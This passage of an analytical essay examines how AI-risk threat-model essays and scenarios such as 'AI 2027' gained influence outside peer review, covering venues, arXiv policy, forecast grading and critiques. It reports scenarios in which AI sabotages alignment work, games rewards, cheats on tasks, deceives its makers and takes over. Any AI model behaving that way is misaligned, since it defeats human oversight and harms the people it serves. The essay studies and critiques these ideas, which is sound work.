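
If the two pieces were equally popular, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 29% of the time. (The calculation treats the ratings as coming from two separate groups. Since the same people rated both pieces, comparing each person's two scores would have been a better test.)

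Participants also all went through the material in the same order. The three lowest-ranked pieces came in consecutive sessions, so a bad reaction to Carlsmith's talk may have affected the ratings of the pieces by Cotra and Christiano. Participants could see who had written each piece, which could have affected the ratings if they trusted machine-learning researchers more. One of the researchers behind the study gave the talk that came second.

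The eight pieces included none of the forum essays discussed above. Participants watched or read the first 37 minutes of Carlsmith's talk, not the report, and Cotra's piece was an earlier introduction. One commenter noted that these two were also the most direct about existential risk. Participants may therefore have disliked the conclusion rather than the reasoning. The study is weak evidence that threat models appeal less to machine-learning researchers than technical introductions do.

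### Why authors stay on the forums

One reason machine-learning conferences rarely take such essays is that people rarely submit them. In 2023 David Krueger, an academic who works on AI safety, recounted urging some safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies to publish at machine-learning venues. They told him that it was a lot of work when they could already talk to everyone they wanted to reach, that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers, and that none of them had the time or motivation to learn.

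Turning a forum post into a paper can take much longer than writing the post. One researcher guessed that a conceptual post had taken less than 20 hours to write, not counting earlier reading and thinking, and then logged 89 hours turning it into a paper for arXiv. A co-author spent another 20 to 60. The co-author thought the extra text, figures and citations had improved the work, but that adopting a scholarly style and struggling with margins had not.

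Conference publishing is also slow. For its 2026 position papers, NeurIPS set a deadline of 6 May and promised decisions on 24 September, 20 weeks later. Christiano published his answer to "AGI Ruin" two weeks after the essay appeared. When Oliver Habryka and colleagues launched the Alignment Forum in 2018, they wrote that two decades earlier they might have founded a conference or a journal. They chose a forum because they expected it to offer faster and more comprehensive peer review.

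The threads under the best-known essays partly support this. Shulman and Ngo questioned *What failure looks like* about as closely as a good referee would, and Christiano admitted that the end of Part I was misleading about timing. But unlike a referee, commenters couldn't hold up the essay until he fixed it. Less famous posts get much less attention. *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, an April 2026 plan for a new journal, describes forum feedback as extremely uneven and often lacking deep expert review for all but the most popular work.

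Krueger argued that outsiders might have valuable expertise, and that more machine-learning researchers were starting to take the risks seriously. He suggested that safety researchers who couldn't write papers could learn or hire help, and that funders could make funding conditional on work that outsiders could find and assess. He also wondered, "cynically", whether staying unpublished protected people from competition, because anyone interested in their area would have to come to them, though he said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives.

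Several readers found this last idea implausible. Anyone can read a forum post for free, and its author may lose the credit if someone else publishes the same idea in a journal. One suggested that if people were fooling themselves, they more likely found academic writing boring and so exaggerated its drawbacks.

A researcher who had worked on alignment full-time for two years without publishing a peer-reviewed paper on it defended that choice by arguing that thousands of academics already have funding that depends on publishing, so a dozen more would change little. Aiming for conferences, the researcher added, could halve the amount of research some people did or push them towards different problems. The researcher had reached many neuroscientists by talking to them directly, and some said that nobody apart from their collaborators and referees had ever read their papers so closely.

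Someone who wrote for both journals and forums replied that few people are that good at making contacts, and that researchers with neither a PhD nor publications find it hard to be taken seriously. They also called publication a public good. A rewrite that takes the author 100 hours and saves 20 readers ten hours each is worth doing overall, but an author who counts only their own time won't do it. In their experience, writing for referees also forced them to think more clearly, and referees would quickly find that some forum work duplicated earlier research.

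Krueger's case is strongest for posts that contain a result outsiders could use. One example from a related discussion, a paper on Goodhart's law, began as a forum post and gathered more than 50 citations. Adapting a threat model for a conference takes time and can also mean cutting its substance. Ngo's essay, for example, had to drop much of its account of the catastrophe. But authors who write only for people who already accept their vocabulary may never hear the objections that an outside specialist would raise first.

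### Position-paper tracks

Since 2024, authors have also been able to submit position papers. *ICML 2024 Call for Position Papers* (Wagstaff, 2023) invited papers that argue for a view, such as a case for or against a research priority. NeurIPS added a similar track in 2025. The table compares the rules ICML and NeurIPS set for their 2026 tracks.

| | ICML | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | Must be non-obvious, falsifiable and defensible against credible alternatives | Must fit in fewer than three sentences |
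| Support | Reasoning, with evidence where appropriate | Reasoning, experiments or literature, but claims about machine-learning systems need technical research behind them |
| Opposing views | Required section | Encouraged |
| Call to action | One of the review criteria | Not among the criteria |

These rules remove the biggest obstacle, because authors no longer need a new result. ICML also tells reviewers that they needn't agree with the position. *Gradual Disempowerment* was accepted under these rules, and the ELLIS Institute Tübingen lists a 2026 ICML paper titled "Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents".

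But both conferences define a position paper as an argument about what should be done, and many threat models are mainly forecasts. *What failure looks like* recommends almost nothing, and it is so vague that it would be hard to count as falsifiable. Critch's post does recommend particular research fields, so it could become a position paper if it relied less on its stories. Yudkowsky could state the claim of "AGI Ruin" in a sentence, but NeurIPS warns that an urgent position still needs a rigorous argument, and much of Christiano's complaint about the list was that it lacked one.

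Cotra's essay comes closest to what these conferences accept. She states her assumptions, explains each step in terms of training, and says which precautions might help. She would mainly have to cut the essay to the nine pages that NeurIPS allows.

In its first year, the NeurIPS position paper track received 657 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and early rejections (Engelhardt and Gorman, 2025, *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*). It accepted 40 of those, about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). At the main track's rate, it would have accepted about 122. The organisers said they had deliberately chosen few papers to give each one more publicity, and had turned away some with high scores. They also passed over some excellent technical papers that seemed too specialised for a broad discussion, so a rejection that year was weak evidence that a paper was bad.

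In 2025, NeurIPS told reviewers of position papers to judge mainly whether a position was compelling and deserved more exposure. For 2026, the organisers wanted standards and acceptance rates closer to those of the other tracks. NeurIPS (2026) announced that it would give more weight to how well a paper was argued and less to whether it was likely to start a discussion, and that it planned to recruit reviewers from the same pool as the other tracks. The new weighting should help carefully reasoned threat models more than vivid ones, though more of their reviewers may now be people used to judging experiments.

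Machine-written submissions have become another problem. NeurIPS (2026) required people to write the final text of position papers substantially themselves, then ran 969 submissions through an AI detector. It gave 28.2% of them the highest possible score, compared with 2.1% of a sample from the evaluations and datasets track. The organisers rejected 178 papers without review and asked for proof that another 123 complied with the rule. Language models can presumably produce a plausible essay more easily than a sound experiment, so conferences and preprint sites could become warier of essays in general.

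### A narrower way onto arXiv

Authors who wanted to reach academic readers without peer review used to be able to post on arXiv, although its moderators do reject some papers. The post that opened a forum discussion about whether to put more posts there suggested that submitting could sometimes take less than an hour. Neel Nanda tried it with a technical post on "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and only later learns the general rule. The moderators rejected a crude PDF as a "blog post", then rejected a properly typeset version.

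One commenter suggested that a post that took less than 300 hours of work probably didn't belong on arXiv. The person who started the discussion thought even Cotra's 2022 essay might not really fit there, and suggested outlets such as *MIT Technology Review* instead.

Since October 2025, arXiv's computer science section has taken review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them through peer review. A taxonomy like Critch and Russell's *TASRA* might now have to wait for that acceptance, as might a paper like Ngo's, which compares itself to a position paper and was on arXiv well before ICLR accepted it.

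A year later arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called this a stopgap while the site works out how to deal with AI-assisted authors. Submissions to arXiv rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, which led to almost 9,000 support requests. Avasthi (2026), who opposes both rules, points out that rejected papers count towards the limit, and complains that the capacity of volunteer moderators now determines how much science appears each month. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not every author, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit.

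Few people write more than two threat models a month, so the limit hardly affects these essays. The 2025 rule matters much more because it applies no matter how many essays an author submits. Other preprint sites have had similar trouble. SocArXiv, which serves the social sciences, stopped taking most papers about AI in November 2025, including theories about AI's future. The site's director wrote that the pause lasted about three months and gave the staff time to write a policy (Cohen, 2026).

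### Philosophy journals and a new alignment journal

Philosophy journals don't require experiments, and they have begun to publish arguments much like those on the forums. In *Philosophical Studies*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden takeover with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until it can no longer withstand a shock. This resembles the breakdown in Part II of *What failure looks like*, though Kasirzadeh's version doesn't depend on AI systems seeking influence.

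Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, respond directly to the complaint about speculation. Their paper appeared in a philosophy journal hosted by the University of Cologne. They begin with two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. Instead of defending a story of destruction, they ask how people might survive, and find four main ways:

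- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable any system that wants to.

They argue that each of these is speculative too. A ban, for example, would have to last for thousands of years while every country had reasons to break it. Sceptics therefore have to say which of these they expect to work, and can't simply call the danger far-fetched.

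Any one of the four would be enough, so the chance of destruction is the chance that all of them fail. If s₁ to s₄ are the chances that each works, assuming the earlier ones have failed, then

P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

Giving each route a 50% chance makes the risk 6.25%. Moderate guesses therefore make survival likely here, but they made it unlikely in Soares's example, where every condition had to hold. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that an optimist would need unreasonable confidence to rule out any significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant, since giving each route a 68% chance lowers the risk to about 1%.

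Philosophers can referee this reasoning, but they may be less able to judge claims about how training works. Publishing in philosophy venues also probably does little to reach machine-learning researchers, if the participants in the Gates and Burns study were typical in disliking philosophy. Carlsmith's shorter report, in an Oxford University Press collection, probably has the same problem.

The Alignment Journal is a more deliberate attempt to fill the gap. *An Alignment Journal coming soon* says the journal gives priority to work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. The journal pays its reviewers and publishes each paper with a summary of their views, including the paper's weaknesses. Its senior editors include Kosoy and Kulveit, and its advisers include Christiano and Krakovna, so people who argued over the essays on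 the forums now help to run it. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced on 22 October that anyone could submit.

According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, the editors will consider "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". They want claims that would still matter if any particular model or benchmark disappeared. They normally require a preprint, but make exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate preprint site doesn't allow. Without these exceptions, an author could need a preprint to submit to the journal and an acceptance to post on arXiv.

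But they reject position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution, and for now are unlikely to review work on AI's effects on society. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, the reply was that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective standards, and that even a slight impression of softness could hurt it early on.

This journal could plausibly publish Cotra's argument, and Carlsmith's premises already have a place in philosophy. *Gradual Disempowerment* would probably fall outside the journal's current scope, but conferences now have a track for papers like it. An author with a story like the production web, or a list like Yudkowsky's, still has no obvious place to send it except the forums, unless they turn it into a different kind of work.

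## How the essays gained influence without peer review

Courses and funders were directing people to threat-model essays long before conferences or journals published much work of this kind. LessWrong lists more than 250 posts and comments that link to *What failure looks like*, dating from March 2019 to at least April 2026. Most of these links come from arguments between forum users, but some come from documents that affect what newcomers read or what gets funded.

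| Date | Document linking to the essay | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | Long-Term Future Fund, grant recommendations | Explains grants |
| October 2021 | AGI Safety Fundamentals, curriculum | Introductory course |
| August 2022 | 80,000 Hours, profile of AI risk | Career advice |
| March and October 2024 | MATS, AI safety strategy curriculum | Training for new researchers |
| February 2025 | Open Philanthropy, research directions it wants to fund | Call for proposals |

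The list is a biased measure of influence because it counts only links from LessWrong and its sister forums, so it would miss a citation in a journal or government report. It also counts many documents twice because their authors posted them on two forums, and it counts rebuttals, such as "What Failure Looks Like is not an existential risk", the same as endorsements. The list does show that people in the field expected each other to know the essay. One reviewer on LessWrong wrote that Part II was still a good abstract description of the kind of scenario they were personally trying to avert.

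Influence on AI companies and governments is harder to trace. A warning about deceptive AI in a safety report may not come from the forums, since Bostrom described the same danger in a 2014 book. DeepMind's 2022 comparison is better evidence, because the team reviewed specific essays by name to help choose its research. The essays also spread as people changed jobs. Richard Ngo, who had questioned *What failure looks like* in its comments, put together the AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and worked at OpenAI. Rohin Shah summarised many of the essays in a newsletter and now leads AGI safety at Google DeepMind.

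### "What 2026 looks like"

The essay that reached furthest outside the field began as a forum post by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's report. He liked Christiano's "tales of doom" but noticed that they had no dates, durations or numbers, and tried to supply them in *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021). He wrote a history of 2022, then wrote 2023 as if that history had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He thought most stories about the future were written backwards from an ending the author had already picked, and hoped to avoid this by working forwards.

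The method makes a story more coherent, but the probabilities for each year still multiply, as they do for Carlsmith's premises. If each year had a 60% chance of being roughly right given the years before it, all five would have about an 8% chance. Kokotajlo expected the world to diverge quickly from his account, and wrote that inventing the details had made it "painfully obvious" how little he knew. He invited anyone who later held the errors against him to produce their own equally detailed forecast from 2021.

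In *What 2026 looks like*, companies build fun but erratic chatbots in 2022 and spend hundreds of millions of dollars training single models in 2023. By 2024 the United States and China are fighting over chips. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. In a small version of Christiano's Part I, a company rewards a chatbot for long conversations, the chatbot starts stalling, and the developers adjust the reward and assume they have fixed the problem.

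An outside grader checked the first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

That is 19 correct out of 35, with the share falling from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third. The blogger Scott Alexander was more enthusiastic in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", except that American restrictions on chip exports and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy came earlier than predicted, and the expected wave of AI propaganda never came. Alexander also wrote that in 2021 only researchers and a few hobbyists had talked to an AI. Kokotajlo's post contradicts this, because he added a correction the next day saying that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users.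 Another reader wondered whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the forecast slightly boring. Very few of those people, however, had written down forecasts of their own with dates.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He had promised a sequel covering 2027 and beyond, but he couldn't speculate as freely in public while he worked there. He left in 2024, a departure that the *New York Times* covered, and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

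### How the authors built "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" came out in April 2025 on its own website. In the scenario, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its programming in early 2027, and China steals its best model. AI then improves itself until it far exceeds people at every mental task, all within about a year. Researchers find signs that the system is sabotaging their alignment work, and someone leaks a memo about it to the *New York Times*. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down, and the scenario has an ending for each choice. If they keep racing, misaligned AI gradually takes over the economy and kills almost everyone in 2030. If they slow down, they align the AI, but a small group of people may end up with most of the power.

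In episode 50 of AXRP (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster and one of the main authors, explained how the team wrote AI 2027. Lifland wrote most of the first draft in early 2024. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. The team also drew on war games and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI.

They wanted the main points to be what they thought most likely, such as the rough date and the AI being misaligned. They then filled in details that they knew were individually improbable. For example, the AI comes to want power and resources for their own sake, and Lifland thought they had given this a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%. Always choosing the likeliest next event would also have made the story too normal. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the likeliest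 course in any one month is that it doesn't happen. But the chance of at least one such event in three years is

1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%

Some of the story's numbers came from the five research supplements that accompany it, but its dates largely did not. The team finished most of the computing forecast early and copied it into the story. They later forecast when advanced AI would arrive, but by then moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a great deal of rewriting. According to Lifland, these later forecasts influenced the spacing between milestones but mainly explained the team's reasoning.

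AI 2027 was not peer reviewed, but it says that hundreds of people commented on drafts, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, though some saw only parts. Far fewer people read a typical conference paper before publication. However, the writers chose whom to ask and could ignore the comments, and several serious errors remained in the forecasting model.

### Who read it

Within a few weeks the AI 2027 site had almost a million visitors, according to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, and team members had given talks at Harvard and OpenAI. Videos about the scenario, including one by the BBC World Service, did unusually well. Lifland had estimated only about a 10% chance of an audience this large.

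US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the essay, and Rodriguez and Cox count him among its millions of readers in their introduction to a podcast about the team's next scenario. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #117* responded to the interview by advising people to write their own essays, because someone might read them. Vance was willing to discuss a pause in AI development but worried about what China would do. One forum user took this as proof that the essay had failed to persuade him, while another thought that getting a vice president even to mention a pause was an immense success for a single piece of writing. The essay reached the White House, but we don't know whether it changed any decision there.

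Lifland and his co-authors had hoped that people who disagreed with *AI 2027* would publish rival scenarios in similar detail, and he was disappointed that few good ones appeared. Many readers argued about the year instead, which the title encouraged. By the time of publication, 2027 was still the single year Kokotajlo thought most likely, but it was no longer his median. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". In January 2026 several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their forecast. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objected that the newspapers had compared the old most likely year with the new median. Some newspapers had also credited Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, who was better known.

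### The critique of the timeline model

The most detailed criticism was *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* (June 2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal. It examines only the forecast of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. One version of that forecast uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. At 80% success, the horizon in early 2025 was about 15 minutes.

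The authors gave roughly 40% probability to a curve in which the horizon doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings, in months, is then

t = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

However many doublings there are, they take less than 45 months in total. The first 20 multiply the horizon by about a million and take about 40 months. The next 20 take less than five. The curve therefore reaches infinity within four years whatever the starting horizon, so an AI that could do only a nanosecond's work in 2025 would become a superhuman programmer before the end of 2029. A Reddit user had tried something like this with the full model, entering 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026.

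A curve like this could be a fair approximation over a short period, as titotal conceded. But the authors gave little reason for choosing 10%, and at first treated the figure as certain even though the result depended heavily on it. They had also publicised a graph that didn't match the curve in their code. To show how little the data limited the possible forecasts, titotal drew six defensible fits, in which the arrival of superhuman programmers ranged from less than a year away to never.

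Lifland checked the critique for errors before publication and accepted several of its points. The team corrected the model, dropped one of its arguments and admitted that the graph was misleading. By July, Lifland's median for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly because of the corrections. He still rejected titotal's broader view that such forecasts are too unreliable to base plans on.

This critique was a form of review, and more thorough than most referees would attempt, since titotal read the code and reran it. But it appeared two months after publication, after most of the visits, and covered only one supplement. A bad timeline model is a reason to doubt the date, but it has little bearing on whether a company would notice that its AI was misaligned, or what the company would do next.

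### How the predictions have done

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports the authors' first scores. On quantitative measures, AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the story. They had predicted a score of 85% by the middle of 2025 on a test of fixing real software bugs, and the best model reached 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Counting each prediction equally would give an overall mean of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged by category instead.

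Their August regrading, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the pace at 70% to 90%. It also marked a prediction as clearly wrong, because China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026. After one year, an outside reader's *AI 2027 Tracker* rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. Most of the rest were partly confirmed or too early to judge. One prediction came true about a year early, when an Anthropic model found thousands of previously unknown security flaws.

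Kokotajlo and Lifland also kept changing their forecasts. The table gives the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 ("AI 2027" published) | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |

In April 2026 the forecasts began to move earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that new models had improved at programming faster than the three had expected. Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

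The largest revision came on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said they had rushed out because it was urgent. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which was five months ahead of the "AI 2027" story on this measure. Three months earlier, even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4%.

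The authors then kept only the model's simulations that matched the new estimate. In half of those, AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers arrives by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect this milestone in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually everything before 2028. They called for an industry-wide pause.

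The title therefore looks better in December 2026 than it did in January. But the authors' median forecast had moved later and then earlier again within twenty months, and METR would not have been surprised by a true speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The scores so far also cover only the ordinary part of the story, because its claims about an AI that deceives its makers and takes over are set in 2027 and later and can't be graded yet.

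### A bestseller on the case for ruin

Yudkowsky and Soares took a more traditional route with their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which the large commercial publisher Little, Brown released in September 2025. It became a *New York Times* bestseller. The book makes the case of "AGI Ruin" for readers with no background in AI, using parables instead of technical vocabulary, and its middle section is a failure story about an AI called Sable. It omits the essay's numbered list and pivotal act, and calls for an international halt.

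Reviewers disagreed about the book. David Shariatmadari of the *Guardian* found it clear and took its warning seriously. Jacob Aron in *New Scientist* found the arguments appealing on the surface but fatally flawed, and Adam Becker attacked the book in *The Atlantic*. Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk*, a magazine with many readers in the effective altruism movement, came closest to the forum debates. Collier thought the claim that humanity gets only one try depended on a sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that the book did too little to argue for such a jump. Christiano, the argument's best-known critic, had made much the same complaint about the list in 2022, and the book gave its new audience little answer to it.

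### What had not reached machine-learning researchers

Despite all this attention, not everyone in AI knows the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, most of them academics, and asked how well they knew several terms. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

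| Term | Field | Little or no familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | AI safety | 33% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | AI safety | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence (the idea that most goals give a reason to seek power) | AI safety | 63% |
| Logistic regression | Machine learning | 2% |
| Markov random fields | Machine learning | 41% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | Machine learning | 43% |

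Instrumental convergence is the basis of nearly every argument about power-seeking in the essays, so the 63% figure is striking. The abstract gives the share who had heard of the term as only 21%, which doesn't match the detailed results. But around two-fifths of the same people barely knew two standard terms from their own subject, so part of the gap may reflect how specialised researchers are. Someone can also understand that an AI might resist being switched off without knowing the term safety researchers use for this.

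Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with the safety terms, and suggests that better explanations would help. But concern may instead lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so more of them shared the concern than knew the terms. Only about one in ten of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied. Those interested in safety were probably more likely to reply, in which case the true level of familiarity is even lower.

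### Informality or reputation?

The forums helped Kokotajlo in 2021. A journal would have been very unlikely to accept an invented history of the next five years. Posting it gave people a dated record to check after ChatGPT appeared, and that record earned him a reputation as a forecaster, which later brought readers to "AI 2027". Informality also made the work faster to publish and correct. The November revision used a METR estimate that was still new, and titotal could publish a long critique without asking an editor. Free access probably mattered less than it seems, because most machine-learning papers are also free to read.

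But thousands of posts appear on LessWrong every year without peer review, and hardly anyone outside the site reads them. At least two other writers had published detailed AI scenarios before "AI 2027", and neither reached anything like its audience. "AI 2027" had a former OpenAI employee whose departure had made the news and a blogger with a large following among its authors, and enough money for more than a year of work. It was also a good story, though a formal paper could in principle be one too. The book had to get past a publisher and readers had to pay for it, so informality explains little of its success, which owes much more to its two well-known authors and a major publisher's marketing.

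Some of the essays would probably have gained influence through their author's job alone, without appearing on a forum. Cotra's and Carlsmith's colleagues at Open Philanthropy would have read their arguments anyway. Publishing them openly mattered more for people outside the organisation, who could then see the reasoning and say where they thought it was wrong, as Soares and Thorstad did.

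## Criticisms of the form, and the replies

Some of the sharpest complaints about threat-model essays come from people who write on the same forums. One of the oldest is about the essays' use of detail, which did a lot to make "AI 2027" so readable.

### Detail and probability

A detailed story often feels more likely than a bare claim, even though every extra detail is one more thing that could turn out wrong. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a mistake they called the conjunction fallacy, which is to rate a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. The rule that people break is

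P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

A and B together can't be more likely than A alone, because A happens every time both happen. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people often judge how likely a description is by how typical it seems, and a longer description can seem more typical.

Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes an experiment with 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in July 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though the first description covered a suspension for any reason.

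Failure stories invite the same mistake. Suppose a story has ten details, and each has a 90% chance of being right if the earlier ones are. The chance that the whole story is right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

A reader who easily accepts every step may finish the story feeling much surer than that. Yudkowsky warned about this in *Burdensome Details*, where he interrupts an imaginary forecast about China and an arms race to ask how the forecaster knows it will be China. "AI 2027" also names China, as the country that steals the leading company's model.

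Defenders of the stories reply that nobody should expect the exact events. A story illustrates a class of outcomes, and the class can be much more likely than any single outcome in it. If 40 mutually exclusive stories each have a 0.5% chance, the chance that one of them comes true is 20%. Many details also don't affect whether the catastrophe happens. If it depends on only three of the ten details, each 90% likely, the chance that all three are right is 0.9³, or about 73%. Critch retold the production web story in different versions to try to find out which details could change without changing the ending.

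A story can also give readers new information. The invasion of Poland gave the second group of analysts a reason for a break in relations that the first group may not have thought of. Similarly, someone who has never heard a plausible route from chatbots to catastrophe can reasonably become more worried after reading one, but they shouldn't think that story is more likely than catastrophe in general.

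This defence works, but it is incomplete. Getting from one story to the probability of its class requires estimating how many similar stories there are and how likely each is, and doing the same for stories in which people notice the problem and fix it. The failure stories don't include these estimates. Carlsmith's premises come closer, but Soares's objection that adding steps lowers the total shows that the arithmetic can also mislead in the other direction.

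A good referee would ask the author which details the ending depends on. But professionals at a forecasting congress made this mistake in 1982, so there is little reason to think referees would avoid it.

### Predictions that nobody can check

The essays differ a great deal in how much they risk being wrong about.

| Essay | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| "What failure looks like" | Nothing with a date |
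| The production web | Nothing with a date. One version counts the days, but from an unspecified start |
| Carlsmith's report | Whether the premises come true, but not fully until 2070 |
| Cotra's essay | Steps in training that researchers can look for in experiments |
| "AGI Ruin" | Almost nothing with a date |
| Ngo's conference paper | Three properties that researchers can look for in models |
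| "Gradual Disempowerment" | Trends such as workers' share of income, without dates |
| "What 2026 looks like" and "AI 2027" | Events and figures for particular years |

Even with dates, theories of deceptive alignment would be hard to test, because they predict that a dangerous AI will behave well until it is able to win. Good behaviour today therefore hardly counts against them. The forum post *Alignment will happen by default* illustrates the difficulty for critics. It argues that models which cheat on tasks recognise that they are doing wrong and admit it when asked. Its author expects that companies now use models to catch the models' own cheating, and says the classic theory would then predict a lot of hidden cheating, which hasn't appeared. (Gray Swan's figures fit this better for GPT-6.2 Astra than for Grok 4.7.) But the author concedes that the biggest objection is that today's models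 may not be smart enough to take over yet.

A small calculation shows how little such evidence can move someone who accepts the theory. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing a set of tests if it is aligned and a 90% chance if it is deceptive, and that we start out thinking the two equally likely. After the model passes, the probability that it is aligned is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

The strongest reply is that this difficulty comes from the subject, not the essays. A suspicion that a colleague is a spy is hard to test for the same reason, and such suspicions are sometimes correct. The opposite claim, that much stronger AI will behave as well as today's, is no easier to test in advance. Researchers can still test the earlier steps in a failure story, as they have begun to do with Cotra's. Authors can also make checkable predictions on side questions. For example, *We aren't worried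 about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, by the AI Futures Project team behind "AI 2027", cites an estimate that training on reasoning problems would grow from between 1% and 10% of computing power to 50% by 2026. AI companies, at least, could check that estimate.

This defence is weaker for "AGI Ruin", which, as lc complained this year, never specifies how powerful "sufficiently powerful" is. Yudkowsky could have given a rough threshold without solving the problem of hidden motives.

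Peer review has a mixed record on falsifiability. ICML tells position-paper writers to make falsifiable claims, yet it accepted "Gradual Disempowerment", which gives no timeline. The two essays with the most checkable predictions never went through peer review.

### A community that judges itself

If events can't yet settle whether an essay is right, it matters a lot who decides that it is good. In 2024 the journal *First Monday* published a study of the people around these forums by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues. They treated AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examined four places where it does its work:

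- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- safety research
- prize competitions

According to the study, groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community, in which recruitment and research reinforce each other. The study opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the forums, then takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the forums. A person like this could first read an essay as a newcomer and be voting on it a few years later.

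The study describes this community closely but deliberately covers little about neighbouring ones, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than, say, academic machine learning. It also doesn't test whether the community's claims are false. A talk notice from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, mentions further research by Ahmed and the same colleagues on alignment researchers' day-to-day work.

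Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* focuses more on money and friendship. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on advanced AI. The article discloses that Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. METR has hired people from the AI companies whose models it evaluates and from organisations close to its funders. Many researchers also live with, work with and date one another in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. The article warns that a few ideas can dominate such a small world because everyone's friends believe them. Language researchers have also complained that newcomers to interpretability ignore mainstream academic venues and so keep reinventing existing methods.

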